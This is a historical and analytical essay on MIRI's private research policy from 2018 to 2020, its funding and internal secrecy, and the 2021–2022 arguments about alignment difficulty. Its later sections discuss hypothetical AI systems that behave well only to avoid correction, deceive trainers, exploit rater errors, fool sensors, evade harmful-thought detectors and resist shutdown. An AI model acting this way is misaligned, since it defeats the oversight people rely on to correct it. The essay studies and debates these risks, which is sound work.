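Soares also thought deconfusion made ideas more persuasive. In 1998, he wrote, conversations about AI risk went in circles, and even people who later became serious thinkers on the subject, including Yudkowsky and Salamon, said things that now sound confused. By 2018 a fourteen-year-old could avoid that confusion by reading *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Soares thought concern about AI risk had begun to spread among machine-learning scientists only after its main proponents had cleared up their own thinking, because good scientists "can smell nonsense". He expected people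 to resolve the remaining confusions one after another, some only after others had been resolved. Small groups had often made such progress, so he saw less reason to spend MIRI's time on enlarging the field.

The claim that others were already doing enough outreach is hard to assess, because Soares gave no figures. Even if most of the field was doing outreach, that might not have been enough, because the field was small. What an extra year of each kind of work would achieve also matters more than how people divided their time. Comparative advantage is a better argument, and MIRI had used it in 2013 too. But it could favor outreach later if MIRI's research prospects got worse or if MIRI had something to say that others weren't saying. Soares was also writing mainly about persuading scientists, so his argument is little help in judging whether anyone was doing enough to persuade governments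 or the public.

Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, focused on this part of the argument in the comments on Bensinger's post. He called the policy "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building a field of alignment, but thought it made sense overall because MIRI was explicitly working only on research. He had been reading the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said that three years of working in isolation had given him confidence in his own ability and freed him from other people's assumptions. Grothendieck is a fair example of what isolation can do, but we seldom hear from mathematicians who worked alone and failed.

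### Hope, and the question of timelines

MIRI later lost hope in this research, but the update gives no sign that despair was behind the policy. Soares thought it "very possible" that MIRI would resolve enough confusion in time to pass its understanding on before anyone built AGI. Nobody on the new program expected it to end soon, and some hoped it would open a way to attack every basic problem in aligning AI for limited tasks. Soares called 2018 an unusually easy time to look for a theory of alignment, because MIRI had already had some successes and the boom in practical AI was likely to prompt ideas.

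MIRI was trying to hire engineers and raise money with this update, so it had a reason to sound hopeful. But pessimism about the research would not explain the policy well, because a group that expects to discover little needn't worry that its discoveries will speed up AGI. Such a group might want to hide a lack of results, and nobody outside MIRI could have ruled that out. Still, MIRI warned donors that its work would be harder for them to judge, which would be an odd thing to volunteer if it was trying to fool them.

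The worry about capabilities also predated the policy. MIRI had given it as a reason for privacy in 2017, and according to Salamon, MIRI acted on this worry before releasing logical induction in 2016. MIRI first made the point about self-censorship publicly when it announced its decision.

Soares admitted that the worry about advancing capabilities matters less if AGI is near, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence how people build it. But he said that MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and that he would not feel comfortable with a course of action "that is safe only in worlds where timelines are short".

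This is a good answer, because MIRI could always publish a result later but could never take one back, and its staff had put a medium-to-high probability on AGI not existing by 2035. But the answer covers only the danger of publishing when AGI is far off. Withholding is also dangerous if AGI is near, because the people training deep-learning systems would need MIRI's results early enough to test and adapt them, and a long delay could make the results worthless.

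Soares thought MIRI's current results weren't practically useful to anyone. If so, withholding them would do little harm, whenever AGI arrived. That reasoning holds for the results MIRI had in 2018, but it is a weaker argument for keeping research private by default, because withholding would do more harm as the research became more successful. Soares recognized that the findings would have to be released eventually, and that a later release leaves others less time to build on them. Timing mattered even more under MIRI's 2017 plan, which relied on leading researchers choosing an alignable kind of AGI early.

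Christiano thought AGI might come from methods like the existing ones, without fundamental new insights, while MIRI's caution made most sense if such insights were still missing. Under Bensinger's post, a commenter called rk asked whether someone who was unsure could support both approaches, by being careful with fundamental insights and working openly on how to align systems like today's. The combination looks consistent, and it would justify a narrower policy than MIRI's. In 2017 MIRI had itself lowered its estimate of how many breakthroughs AI still needed. That may have been a reason to worry less about supplying one by accident, but if only one or two were missing, revealing one would do more harm.

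### What outsiders could have contributed

The comparison with Faraday helps MIRI's case less than it first appears to, because in Soares's version Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday. Faraday had to let Maxwell see his notebooks, even if he did not have to promote them. If MIRI kept its research private, whoever distilled it would almost certainly have to work there already. Soares made an exception for an outside project that approached MIRI and was committed to the common good, careful about security and interested in deconfusion.

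Keeping research private also makes mistakes harder to notice. By MIRI's definition, confused people talk nonsense by accident, so they may not realize they are doing it. If good scientists can detect incoherent concepts, as Soares believed, then their reactions are evidence about whether MIRI is making progress, and the policy gave up much of that evidence. Explaining a result can also help the people who discovered it. Soares wrote that the researchers behind logical induction had become less confused while writing "Logical Induction", which weakens the claim that writing up results mostly slows research down.

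The comments on Bensinger's post suggest what kind of feedback MIRI stood to lose by keeping its research private. One reader, John Maxwell, suggested that MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" in two senses. In machine learning, the word nearly always means finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function. MIRI also used it for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences, and Maxwell thought the two activities had little in common. He may have been wrong, but "optimization" was one of the words Soares said he couldn't explain without risking nonsense.

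Readers could say much less about the research they had not seen. Charlie Steiner wondered what an alternative to gradient descent would look like. He argued that a system that recognizes cats has to be complicated, and he doubted that a different kind of model would change that, though perhaps one could build it from reusable pieces small enough for a person to understand. Readers could not tell whether MIRI had a good answer or needed to hear the objection.

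John Maxwell also argued for having several independent safety teams. He cited an account of NASA giving three teams the same specification and having the resulting programs vote, since they were unlikely to all fail in the same place. Working privately would help keep MIRI's approach independent. But one team can catch another's mistake only if someone compares their approaches, and MIRI would have to disclose its approach to make that possible.

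Donald Hobson wrote that someone who had not yet entered the field, but might join MIRI in five years, would be reading its existing work to see whether they were suited to it. He suggested that MIRI put even rough notes online once it understood an area well enough to be confident they were safe. TurnTrout, who planned a dissertation on AI systems with limited impact, expected to find it frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had, but understood the reasons for the policy and thought it might be beneficial.

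Nobody from MIRI replied in the thread, but Soares had addressed part of the complaint in the update. He acknowledged that losing collaboration with outside researchers on deconfusion was a real drawback, and he invited them to get in touch or consider joining MIRI. Those who joined to work on the projects MIRI found most exciting would have to move to Berkeley.

Hobson's suggestion points to another policy that MIRI's beliefs would have supported. MIRI could have kept new ideas private at first, then released them after a safety review unless someone objected. Researchers could still have explored ideas before vetting them, and MIRI could still have withheld anything that looked dangerous. The argument for the stricter default is that researchers who expect their ideas to be released eventually might start censoring themselves again, and that reviewing and writing up ideas would take time.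 Judging how much these problems matter depends on the same impressions from closed rooms and retreats.

MIRI's stated beliefs therefore support thinking in private more strongly than keeping finished results private by default. The default also required MIRI to recognize when a result was ready and release it while developers could still use it. Soares wanted to wait until MIRI's understanding was "significantly more distilled", but he gave no date and no test for when it would be.

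## The private program's course and its abandonment, 2018–2020

In 2018, MIRI accepted several drawbacks of keeping its research private because it expected privacy to make the work go considerably faster. Over the next two years, it hired almost as many researchers as it wanted and received its largest grant up to then. But the research went too slowly, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that the program had largely failed.

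### Hiring

MIRI had expected the policy to make recruiting harder. It aimed to add ten researchers in 2018 and 2019. By late November 2018 it had added two, but MIRI (2018) still considered the target "doable (though ambitious)". In its December 2019 fundraising post, MIRI (2019) reported eight new research staff and expected a ninth in February, which would bring the research team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial. MIRI hoped to add around ten more by the end of 2021.

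Secrecy therefore didn't stop MIRI from growing, though it may have made growth more expensive. MIRI typically found its hires through AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of free workshops that each lasted four and a half days. It ran eight in 2019 and planned ten for 2020. At the workshops, programmers who couldn't read MIRI's research could get to know the people doing it. MIRI could afford to recruit this widely partly because donors had given it far more in 2017 than it expected.

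The total also includes people whose main work was not secret. Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell programmer, joined to develop programming languages that are efficient and allow strong guarantees about what a program will do, and he also helped with MIRI's engineering projects. Evan Hubinger, a former OpenAI intern, planned to continue a research agenda he had already published. The total leaves out any good candidates who never applied because they couldn't see what they would be working on.

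### Spending and grants

MIRI's spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to about $3.5 million in 2018 and $6 million in 2019. In its year-end update, MIRI (2020) expected to have spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. The 2019 and 2020 figures were both above the ranges MIRI had forecast a year earlier. It exceeded the 2020 forecast largely because it relocated staff and took other precautions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

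MIRI's income held up. It had raised about $4.3 million in 2018 by November 25, but nearly all of this came in before it announced the policy, so the figure is weak evidence of how donors reacted. The 2020 figures are better evidence. By December of that year, MIRI counted $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other donors. The total, about $6.4 million, was more than the $5.8 million it had raised in 2017, its best year until then, but more than two thirds of it came from Open Philanthropy.

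Open Philanthropy had been a doubtful supporter, but in October 2017 it followed its 2016 grant with a much larger one of $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant, gives as the main new evidence a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the field regarded as outstanding. Most of the advice Open Philanthropy had received still left it skeptical, but it now had a much stronger case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other AI safety work. It had also made more grants in the area, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

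Open Philanthropy made two more grants to MIRI after the move to private research. The first was for about $2.65 million over two years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019), and the second, in April 2020, was for $7.7 million over two years. Both times, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that a committee's combined judgments had set the amount. It published no new assessment of the research, and its public case for funding MIRI still depended on logical induction, which belonged to a different program. The committee may have known more, but other donors could not learn from what Open Philanthropy did not publish.

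The new grant and money left from the 2019 grant together covered roughly 60% of the budgets MIRI expected for 2020 and 2021, according to its announcement (MIRI (2020)). Among smaller funders, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave $300,000, half of what MIRI had counted on, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave $100,000. MIRI said the grants put it in "an unexpectedly good position to grow", but eight months later it was giving up the program it had wanted to grow.

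Soares had predicted that donors would find it harder to tell whether MIRI deserved their money, not that they would give less. An increase in donations is consistent with that prediction.

### Judging research that outsiders could not read

Ben Hoskin, who reviews AI safety organizations every year to help donors choose between them, compared what each group had published with what it had spent. He had donated to MIRI for years and thought its work groundbreaking and hard to replace, but he stopped donating in 2018 because of its lack of disclosure. He wrote that MIRI had published essentially nothing that year, with a few exceptions, while its budget was larger than that of almost any other group he reviewed.

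Hoskin did not think the policy was foolish, because if some research is dangerous to publish, donors who insist on seeing it push researchers to reveal things they shouldn't. But a donor who funds anyone claiming to have important secrets will eventually fund someone who has none. Hoskin could not rule out that MIRI was silent because it had found nothing worth publishing, or because its members enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets, though he said its staff had been very generous with their time in helping him understand their work.

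He suggested that a few large donors could read the private work and vouch for it to the others. MIRI would have had to trust only a handful of people, and small donors would have had some basis for deciding whether to give. Open Philanthropy was the obvious candidate, but it did not vouch for the private work on its grant pages.

A year later, his view of the policy had hardly changed. He also gave little weight to MIRI's statement that progress in 2019 had been slower than expected, because he thought differences between such reports mostly reflect how optimistic organizations are or how keen they are to sell themselves. The statement turned out to be the best public clue to what happened next, though his reasoning is sensible as a general rule and outsiders had almost nothing to check the statement against.

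### Secrecy inside MIRI

MIRI had also expected secrecy to cause friction and administrative work. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, described some of it in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021; CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality). She recalled that MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. Many of her colleagues had secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. She and other researchers were told not even to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

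Taylor said she was also pressured not to publish a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, on the grounds that a real conversation about the question would make AI come sooner.

Taylor left before MIRI announced the 2018 policy, so her account covers only the start of the private program. If the rule against asking colleagues about their work lasted, it would have undercut the best argument for the policy, since researchers can't share ideas freely inside MIRI if they don't know what others there are working on. It would also have deprived MIRI of some internal criticism, which it needed more once outsiders could no longer read its work.

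Readers of Taylor's post disagreed about whether the rule made sense. One thought it absurd to keep secrets from people who understood the danger just as well, because secrecy would only make them less productive. Another answered that armies and intelligence agencies routinely limit each secret to those who need it, since even trustworthy people slip up occasionally and do less damage if they know less. Limiting secrets this way works best where someone can tell who needs to know what. That was difficult at MIRI because its researchers were looking for basic concepts, and it is hard to predict which colleague will see the flaw in one.

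Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that he felt misunderstood on some specific claims. His example, which did not concern the secrecy rules, was a plan to use a limited AGI to design technology that could upload a human mind. He had meant it as his best concrete idea for humanity, though he was not very confident it would work, and not as something MIRI in particular had to do.

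Most of Taylor's post is about mental health, including a psychotic break she had in October 2017. She thought it unsurprising that someone would come to believe they could destroy everything after more than a year among people who took seriously the idea that a blog post might destroy the world. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander disputed her explanation and blamed a social circle outside MIRI, though he said he lacked hard evidence for some of his points. Taylor responded in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). Her description of the secrecy rules does not depend on which of them is right about the causes of her illness.

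### The research that stayed public

In the discussion under Soares's reply, one reader complained that MIRI couldn't decide whether it was an advocacy or a research organization. Another said it was obviously a research organization, because it "basically hasn't said anything for the last 4 years".

That was an exaggeration, since agent foundations work continued alongside the private program and MIRI kept hiring for it, though much more slowly. MIRI also kept grading some of this work. For example, *2018 in review* (2019) rated progress on subsystem alignment, the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole, as a 2, or "weak-to-modest", which matched the forecast.

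Much of that progress went into *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, Garrabrant and three co-authors. Training searches for a network that scores well on some measure. The paper is about the possibility that the resulting network also searches, comparing possible actions and choosing the one that best serves its own goal, which may differ from the measure the developers used. Soares had used human evolution to illustrate this worry, and the paper gave other researchers terms for discussing it and conditions under which it might arise.

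MIRI said that producing the paper had "significantly clarified our own thinking", and it was extremely happy with the conversations and research that followed elsewhere. As with logical induction, the time spent explaining the work had some benefit.

MIRI named two pieces of its public work from 2020 as the most interesting. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agency without first assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one can consider.

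Readers can infer little from this about the quality of the private research, because MIRI warned that its public work was generally unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In December 2019, Soares reported that the private program had moved more slowly than expected, but that he had "a sense of steady progress" and felt less confused each week. He and his colleagues would run into a difficulty, stare at it for hours, and then realize they had been thinking about something wrongly. He gave the example of discovering that order theory, the mathematics of how things can rank above or below one another, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. With such realizations, pieces of different frameworks turned out to be the same, and the frameworks became simpler.

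He was also disappointed that exciting results had not come sooner and that he had spent more time than expected clearing up his own confusion and shoring up his frameworks. He wrote that years can pass between sizable results in this kind of research, but he thought the program was on a productive track and expected such results "reasonably soon".

Feeling less confused is weak evidence of progress, because people often feel that way when they have found an elegant framework, even a wrong one. A better test is whether the new concepts let someone do something they couldn't do before, and by that test Soares had little to report. MIRI was asking donors for $1 million in the same post, which gave it a reason to stress the positive, so it deserves credit for including the disappointment.

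MIRI also said it was optimistic that more research staff would speed up progress. By the end of 2020 it had spent more than twice as much as in 2018, and progress was still too slow. The pandemic makes this a poor test of whether the program mainly needed more people, but it is some evidence against that idea.

The pandemic may have helped MIRI reach its decision. In March 2020, MIRI largely moved its operations out of Berkeley to more rural areas, where many researchers lived and worked together in quarantine groups. Coordination and research felt faster to them. They got feedback sooner, put more effort into experiments that could settle important questions, and changed direction more often. MIRI described its move away from the 2017 research directions as the biggest of these changes in direction.

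Soares announced in MIRI's year-end update that the project he had been most excited about, the search for an alternative to gradient descent, had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. In its December newsletter, MIRI said more mildly that it had made less concrete progress than expected and was scaling the work back.

The program failed in the sense that the two people who led the research lost confidence in it, which doesn't prove that the approach can't work. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory and thought that someone might rescue the projects by working out what had gone wrong.

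After the decision, some of the program's staff left MIRI because it was moving away from work they were particularly suited to. Others stayed and tried to rescue the research, and a third group went on to other experiments. MIRI didn't say how many people were in each group. It didn't hold a winter fundraiser, partly because it already had enough support and partly because it wanted firmer plans to present to donors first.

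### The argument from slowness

Soares said that MIRI stopped partly because the work was going slowly. Alignment researchers face a deadline, he argued, because someone will eventually build AGI whether or not they have finished. If a project is slow enough, its researchers do better to switch to one with a real chance of influencing how people build the first AGI systems.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project needs another fifteen years at its present pace, and that there is a 40% chance AGI will take longer than that. The project then has at most a 40% chance of finishing in time, even if the theory behind it is certainly right. If the theory has only a 50% chance of being right, the project's chance of succeeding in time is at most 20%. A new project with a 25% chance is then the better choice, even if the old one addresses a more central part of the problem.

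The reasoning is sound. MIRI had worried about timelines since at least 2017 and had told donors in 2019 that progress was slow, so it did not invent the reasoning afterwards to excuse a failure. MIRI also did not need to know why the program was slow before stopping it, because the deadline was the same whatever the cause.

But the calculation needs an alternative with better odds, and MIRI didn't have one. Its research leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from others, and said their next projects were unlikely to resemble the ones popular elsewhere. Giving up a program they had little hope in made sense only if they believed that looking for a new one was more likely to succeed than repairing it. They never explained why it would be, although they kept some staff on the rescue effort and so didn't rely entirely on the search.

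In December 2020, MIRI listed three possibilities for its future, all of them research, which it could also combine. It might house a variety of research approaches under one roof, commit to an entirely new approach if it found one with a real chance of working, or carry insights from the 2017 directions into later work. MIRI's stated beliefs would also have supported trying to slow AI development to give research more time, but the list did not include that option.

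### Three possible causes

Soares was unsure why the program had failed. He named three possible causes: mistakes in how MIRI carried out the research, the difficulty of the subject, and flaws in the underlying theory.

The lesson for others depends on the cause. If MIRI executed a good idea badly, another team should try it again. If the theory was wrong, other researchers should know which part, so they don't spend years rediscovering the mistake. If the subject is just very hard, any group looking for new foundations will probably be slow too, and the world needs either a less ambitious kind of alignment or much more time.

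MIRI's public statements fit all three explanations. Research felt faster in the quarantine groups, which suggests that the earlier way of working had held people back. But the better conditions led MIRI to drop the program sooner. In 2019 Soares complained that he was spending his time shoring up frameworks, which one would expect if the subject was very hard, or if the frameworks were wrong and kept needing repairs. Many staff still had hope in the theory, but this is only weak evidence against the third explanation, because people who have worked on a theory for years are seldom its harshest judges.

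An outsider would need to know what MIRI had tried and where each attempt got stuck to tell the explanations apart, but the December 2020 update did not include these details. MIRI may have had good reason to withhold them, since a failed attempt to build an alignable optimizer could still contain ideas that help someone build an ordinary one, and some staff were still trying to rescue the program.

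The omission also follows from the design of MIRI's policy. Soares had wanted to wait until MIRI understood its results better. A successful program would eventually reach that point, but one abandoned halfway may never. The policy therefore tended to keep failures private the longest, even though a clear account of a dead end may be more useful to other researchers than a half-finished success and is less likely to help anyone build AGI.

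## Why MIRI judged alignment out of reach, 2021–2022

MIRI gave up its main research program in December 2020 and spent the next two years looking for a new plan without finding one. During that time, Yudkowsky and Soares published their reasons for thinking that nobody was on course to solve alignment before someone built AGI. MIRI later used the same reasons to argue for halting AI development, but it had not yet drawn that conclusion in 2021 and 2022.

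### Two years without a main plan

According to MIRI's account of January 2024, it spent 2021 and 2022 searching for more promising plans, supporting its older research on a smaller scale, talking with others working on the dangers of AI, and writing up its background views. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it. MIRI also helped set up a shared office for other organizations, including Redwood Research, a newer alignment group. It often sent engineers there when they didn't meet its own narrow requirements.

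MIRI's research efforts were small. Yudkowsky had a handful of ideas that his colleagues thought worth trying, but MIRI lacked people who could lead work on them without his constant guidance. Candidates could prove themselves in the Visible Thoughts Project, which collected stories annotated with the thinking behind each step to train language models. Rob Bensinger, who often explained MIRI's views in public, said MIRI would also help anyone with a remotely hopeful alignment idea find funding, inside MIRI or elsewhere.

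In late 2021, MIRI began publishing a long series of discussions, mostly chat logs, called *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. Yudkowsky argued with Richard Ngo of OpenAI about how hard alignment is, and with Paul Christiano about whether AI would improve gradually or in a sudden jump. Rohin Shah of DeepMind joined for the last discussion. The disagreement with Christiano affects how hopeful anyone should be, because if progress is gradual, researchers can practice on systems nearly as capable as the first dangerous ones. One puzzled reader thought that Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on everything important, such as that AI companies should be far more careful, and differed only about what the world would look like shortly before the end.

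In one of the discussions, Yudkowsky wrote that he considered "the present gameboard to look incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought people could only hope that his picture of the problem was wrong in some helpful way, and prepare to take advantage of it. When someone asked how he would reassign the field's researchers, he first answered that he didn't know. But he wanted to be able to run sizable machine-learning projects with trustworthy people who would not publish the results, because he thought any lucky break would probably require it.

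### "Death with Dignity"

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people should aim to help it die with slightly more dignity. At the end of the post, an imaginary reader asks whether it is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, then tells the reader to decide by working out what is true.

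Yudkowsky defined "dignity" as humanity's log odds of survival, log₂(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of survival and p/(1 − p) is the odds. Doubling the odds always adds one unit of dignity, which raises a 50% chance of survival to about 67% but a 0.1% chance only to about 0.2%. He thought humanity's chance was so low that even excellent work would barely change it, so he suggested that people count units of dignity instead.

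He also had a practical reason. If his pessimism turned out to be mistaken somewhere, the people best placed to benefit would be those who had kept working on the problem as it really looked. He warned against assuming that a scheme will work because everyone is doomed otherwise, since people who do this once tend to do it again. If a plan needs three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all three hold is less than 1%.

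Readers disagreed about how literally to take the post. Some thought MIRI had given up, or adopted despair as a policy. Bensinger answered them in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. He said that only the title and the answer about April Fools' Day were jokes, and the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view. Much of MIRI's research leadership thought success very unlikely and would make decisions accordingly. But MIRI had not given up, and did not require its staff to share Yudkowsky's estimate or his way of motivating himself.

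Bensinger had surveyed researchers about a year earlier, and the five who answered from MIRI put the risk of AI going badly wrong at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five answers may not represent the whole staff, but some of these researchers were much more hopeful than Yudkowsky.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the same forum, accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximize its log odds of survival. ("Outs" are the cards that could still save a losing hand.) The author still found the framing depressing and doubted that it would help. The disagreement was mostly about what motivates people, rather than MIRI's reasons for pessimism.

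MIRI's pessimism also began before 2022. According to one newspaper's paraphrase, Soares said in 2014 that there was only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate of humanity's chances rose above 10% after the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him. It fell again when the political situation got worse and he decided that some important people understood the problem less well than he had thought. The failure of the 2017 research directions was therefore not the only reason for his pessimism, since his estimate had also changed with his view of how well people would cooperate.

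### The first critical try

Yudkowsky gave the fullest version of his argument in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which he posted in June 2022. MIRI has since put an updated edition on its website. His standard for success is low. He would accept an AGI that could do one decisive job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't claim that alignment is impossible, and he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

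He thinks people will fail because they have limited time and cannot learn from the most important mistakes. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At some level of capability, an unaligned AI system can kill everyone.
2. Researchers can safely experiment on weaker systems, but nobody will be left to correct a fatal mistake with a system at that level.
3. Their methods therefore have to work the first time on a system more capable than any they have safely tested.
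4. Some problems may first appear at that level. For example, a system may understand that it is in training and behave well only to avoid correction.
5. Staying below the dangerous level doesn't solve the problem, because somebody else will go beyond it.

Yudkowsky supposed that within two years of the first group becoming able to destroy the world with AGI, five others would be able to as well. The leading group would therefore have to use its AGI to stop the others, which he called a "pivotal" use. His example was destroying all GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he said this mildly exaggerated what was necessary. He argued that a system able to do this would also be powerful enough to kill everyone, so the leading group couldn't make it safe by making it weak. MIRI's 2017 plan had relied on a similar use of AGI, but by 2022 Yudkowsky saw no safe way to carry it out.

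In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, published on June 19, 2022, Paul Christiano agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they could learn from experiments and failures before then. He wrote that researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures, unmet standards for understanding what happens inside a network, and unanswered theoretical questions. They could also study deception before it became dangerous. They would lose anyway if they couldn't solve deception, and solving it would let them study the problems it had been hiding.

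He also expected developers to keep training their systems as capability increased, so he saw no reason for a single leap from safe systems to dangerous ones. Before any AI could easily overpower humanity, other AIs would already be doing slightly less impressive things, including alignment research. He thought people could use that research even if they couldn't have produced it, because checking an idea is usually much easier than having it.

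"AGI Ruin" partly anticipates these replies. Yudkowsky argues that early experiments help only if researchers foresee the dangerous problems, reproduce them in weaker systems, and find solutions that still work in stronger ones. To illustrate the difficulty of checking, he imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. They could examine every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics they don't know.

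Christiano is right that "only one critical try" doesn't imply "no useful practice". The argument therefore can't establish near-certain failure without the premise that the first dangerous system will differ greatly from the last safe one. Yudkowsky believed this, but he and Christiano had failed to agree on it in 2021.

### Why good training may not produce good goals

Yudkowsky's second argument is that training a system to behave well does not ensure that it has the goals its developers want. Gradient descent reduces a measure of error that depends only on the network's outputs. Suppose developers train an assistant until it always acts honestly and helpfully. It might care about its users, it might want high ratings, or it might want something unrelated and have worked out that good behavior will keep developers from changing it. All three systems would behave the same way in training,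 so the developers could not tell from that behavior which one they had.

Soares and the 2019 paper on learned optimization had already made much of this argument. *AGI Ruin* adds that the measure developers use to train the system will also be wrong. Human raters make systematic errors, and a system that learns exactly what earns high ratings will learn to exploit those errors. A sufficiently capable system could also seize control of the ratings. MIRI's 2016 agenda had included a small version of this problem, in which a system fools its own sensors instead of putting a strawberry in the room. Yudkowsky argues more generally that no rule about what a webcam shows can guarantee that the world itself is safe.

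Developers could try to look inside the network, but Yudkowsky thought they had little idea what was going on there. If they used a detector of harmful thoughts in training, they would train the system partly to have fewer such thoughts and partly to have thoughts the detector missed. And even if they learned that a system was planning to kill them, they still wouldn't know how to build one that wasn't.

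Christiano agreed with much of this. He accepted that rewarding a system doesn't generally make it want the reward, and that very different motives could produce good behavior in training once a system was capable enough. But he thought evolution was a weak analogy because developers can shape training deliberately, and he preferred to compare training with animal breeding. He thought humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely stay that way across the current range of human behavior. If the smartest of these friendly humans carefully ran the breeding program, he thought it might break down only at abilities far beyond those of current humans.

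The breeding analogy is better in that breeders have a goal in mind, which evolution doesn't, but worse in that a dog can't work out what the breeder is testing for. Christiano expected the method to fail eventually and thought the comparison supported only a "much more tentative conclusion" than Yudkowsky's, but that conclusion is still far from near-certain failure.

They also disagreed about whether developers could overcome a system's incentive to resist correction. Yudkowsky compared training a capable system to accept shutdown with training a system that understands arithmetic to believe that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might learn the exception for familiar cases, but the exception would probably fail in new ones. MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to get itself shut down.

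Christiano thought this failure was not much evidence. Society had spent very little effort on alignment, and he believed that MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. That is harsh, but he is right that a small group's failure is weak evidence about a problem few others have tried. The same applies to the failure of the 2017 research directions.

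### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted what he called a "sharp left turn", when AI systems start to work well in domains far beyond their training and can reshape the world as humans can but chimpanzees can't. He thought their alignment would predictably fail to carry over to those domains.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky concluded that once a system's capabilities start to generalize far, they generalize further than its alignment. When a system has a false belief about the world, it makes wrong predictions, and training can correct the faulty reasoning behind them. Better reasoning then helps in many domains at once. But a system with the wrong goal can still predict everything correctly, and if its goal happens to match the developers' goal in every training case, nothing in those cases will correct it.

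Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution, which Soares had also used. The abilities that helped our ancestors survive also took people to the Moon, but human goals did not come to match what evolution had selected for. He thinks many such failures could appear at about the same time, because a rapid gain in capability would upset many of the conditions that had kept an AI system's behavior acceptable.

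Christiano also conceded part of this. He thought an AI would learn a good model of its environment more robustly than a general habit of being nice. But he did not expect sharp gains in capability, and he thought Yudkowsky was misapplying the example of primate evolution. With gradual gains, developers could notice when a system's behavior got worse in new domains and retrain it. In a post listed on the Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page, Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda argued that people may be able to predict such turns. A warning would help only if developers then stopped or knew how to fix the problem.

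The argument was still unresolved in 2025, when Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, also presented the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. He suggested that the two sides were partly making different assumptions about how much autonomy AI systems have and how closely people supervise them.

This explains much of the disagreement. Contact with the world corrects a system's false beliefs but not its goals, so people have to correct the goals. They can do so as long as they supervise the system and understand what it is doing. If it learns and acts alone for long periods, its abilities can keep improving while nobody checks what it is trying to achieve. The likelihood of a sharp left turn would then depend partly on what AI companies choose to build. Byrnes ended up mostly pessimistic, though he suggested some approaches that might work.

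### What language models show

In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models should have made MIRI more hopeful. He was thinking of older arguments, such as a 2017 talk in which Soares retold the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fills a cauldron and then floods the workshop. The apprentice wanted a full cauldron but also cared about countless other things that his instruction left out. Writing them all down in a form a computer can use looked extremely hard.

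GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, can usually predict whether ordinary people would approve of an outcome described to it, such as a flooded workshop, about as well as an ordinary person could. Barnett argued that developers could use these predictions as a measure of human values, so they now had something close to what Soares's apprentice had lacked, and they had it before AI became dangerous. He thought this was good news that MIRI had not expected and should acknowledge.

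MIRI answered that it had never doubted that a smart AI would understand human values, but worried that the AI would not act on them. A system can predict exactly what people would approve of and use that knowledge to please them, deceive them or remove them as obstacles. By this account, GPT-4's good judgment showed an ability to predict people, and Yudkowsky had always expected such abilities to generalize well.

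Barnett replied that he did not think anyone had solved the problem of giving a system the right inner goals. He suspected that a full solution would at least require people to understand how a network works internally, which they were not close to doing. He was arguing that a different problem, specifying what people want, had turned out to be easier than MIRI's earlier examples suggested.

The record partly supports both of them. MIRI's distinction between understanding a goal and having it predates GPT-4. Soares had used evolution to make the point in 2018, and Christiano listed a version of it among his agreements with Yudkowsky in June 2022. But MIRI had also treated choosing the right objective as a large part of the difficulty. Its 2016 agenda listed this as one of two main challenges, and Soares had graded progress on "value specification" separately.

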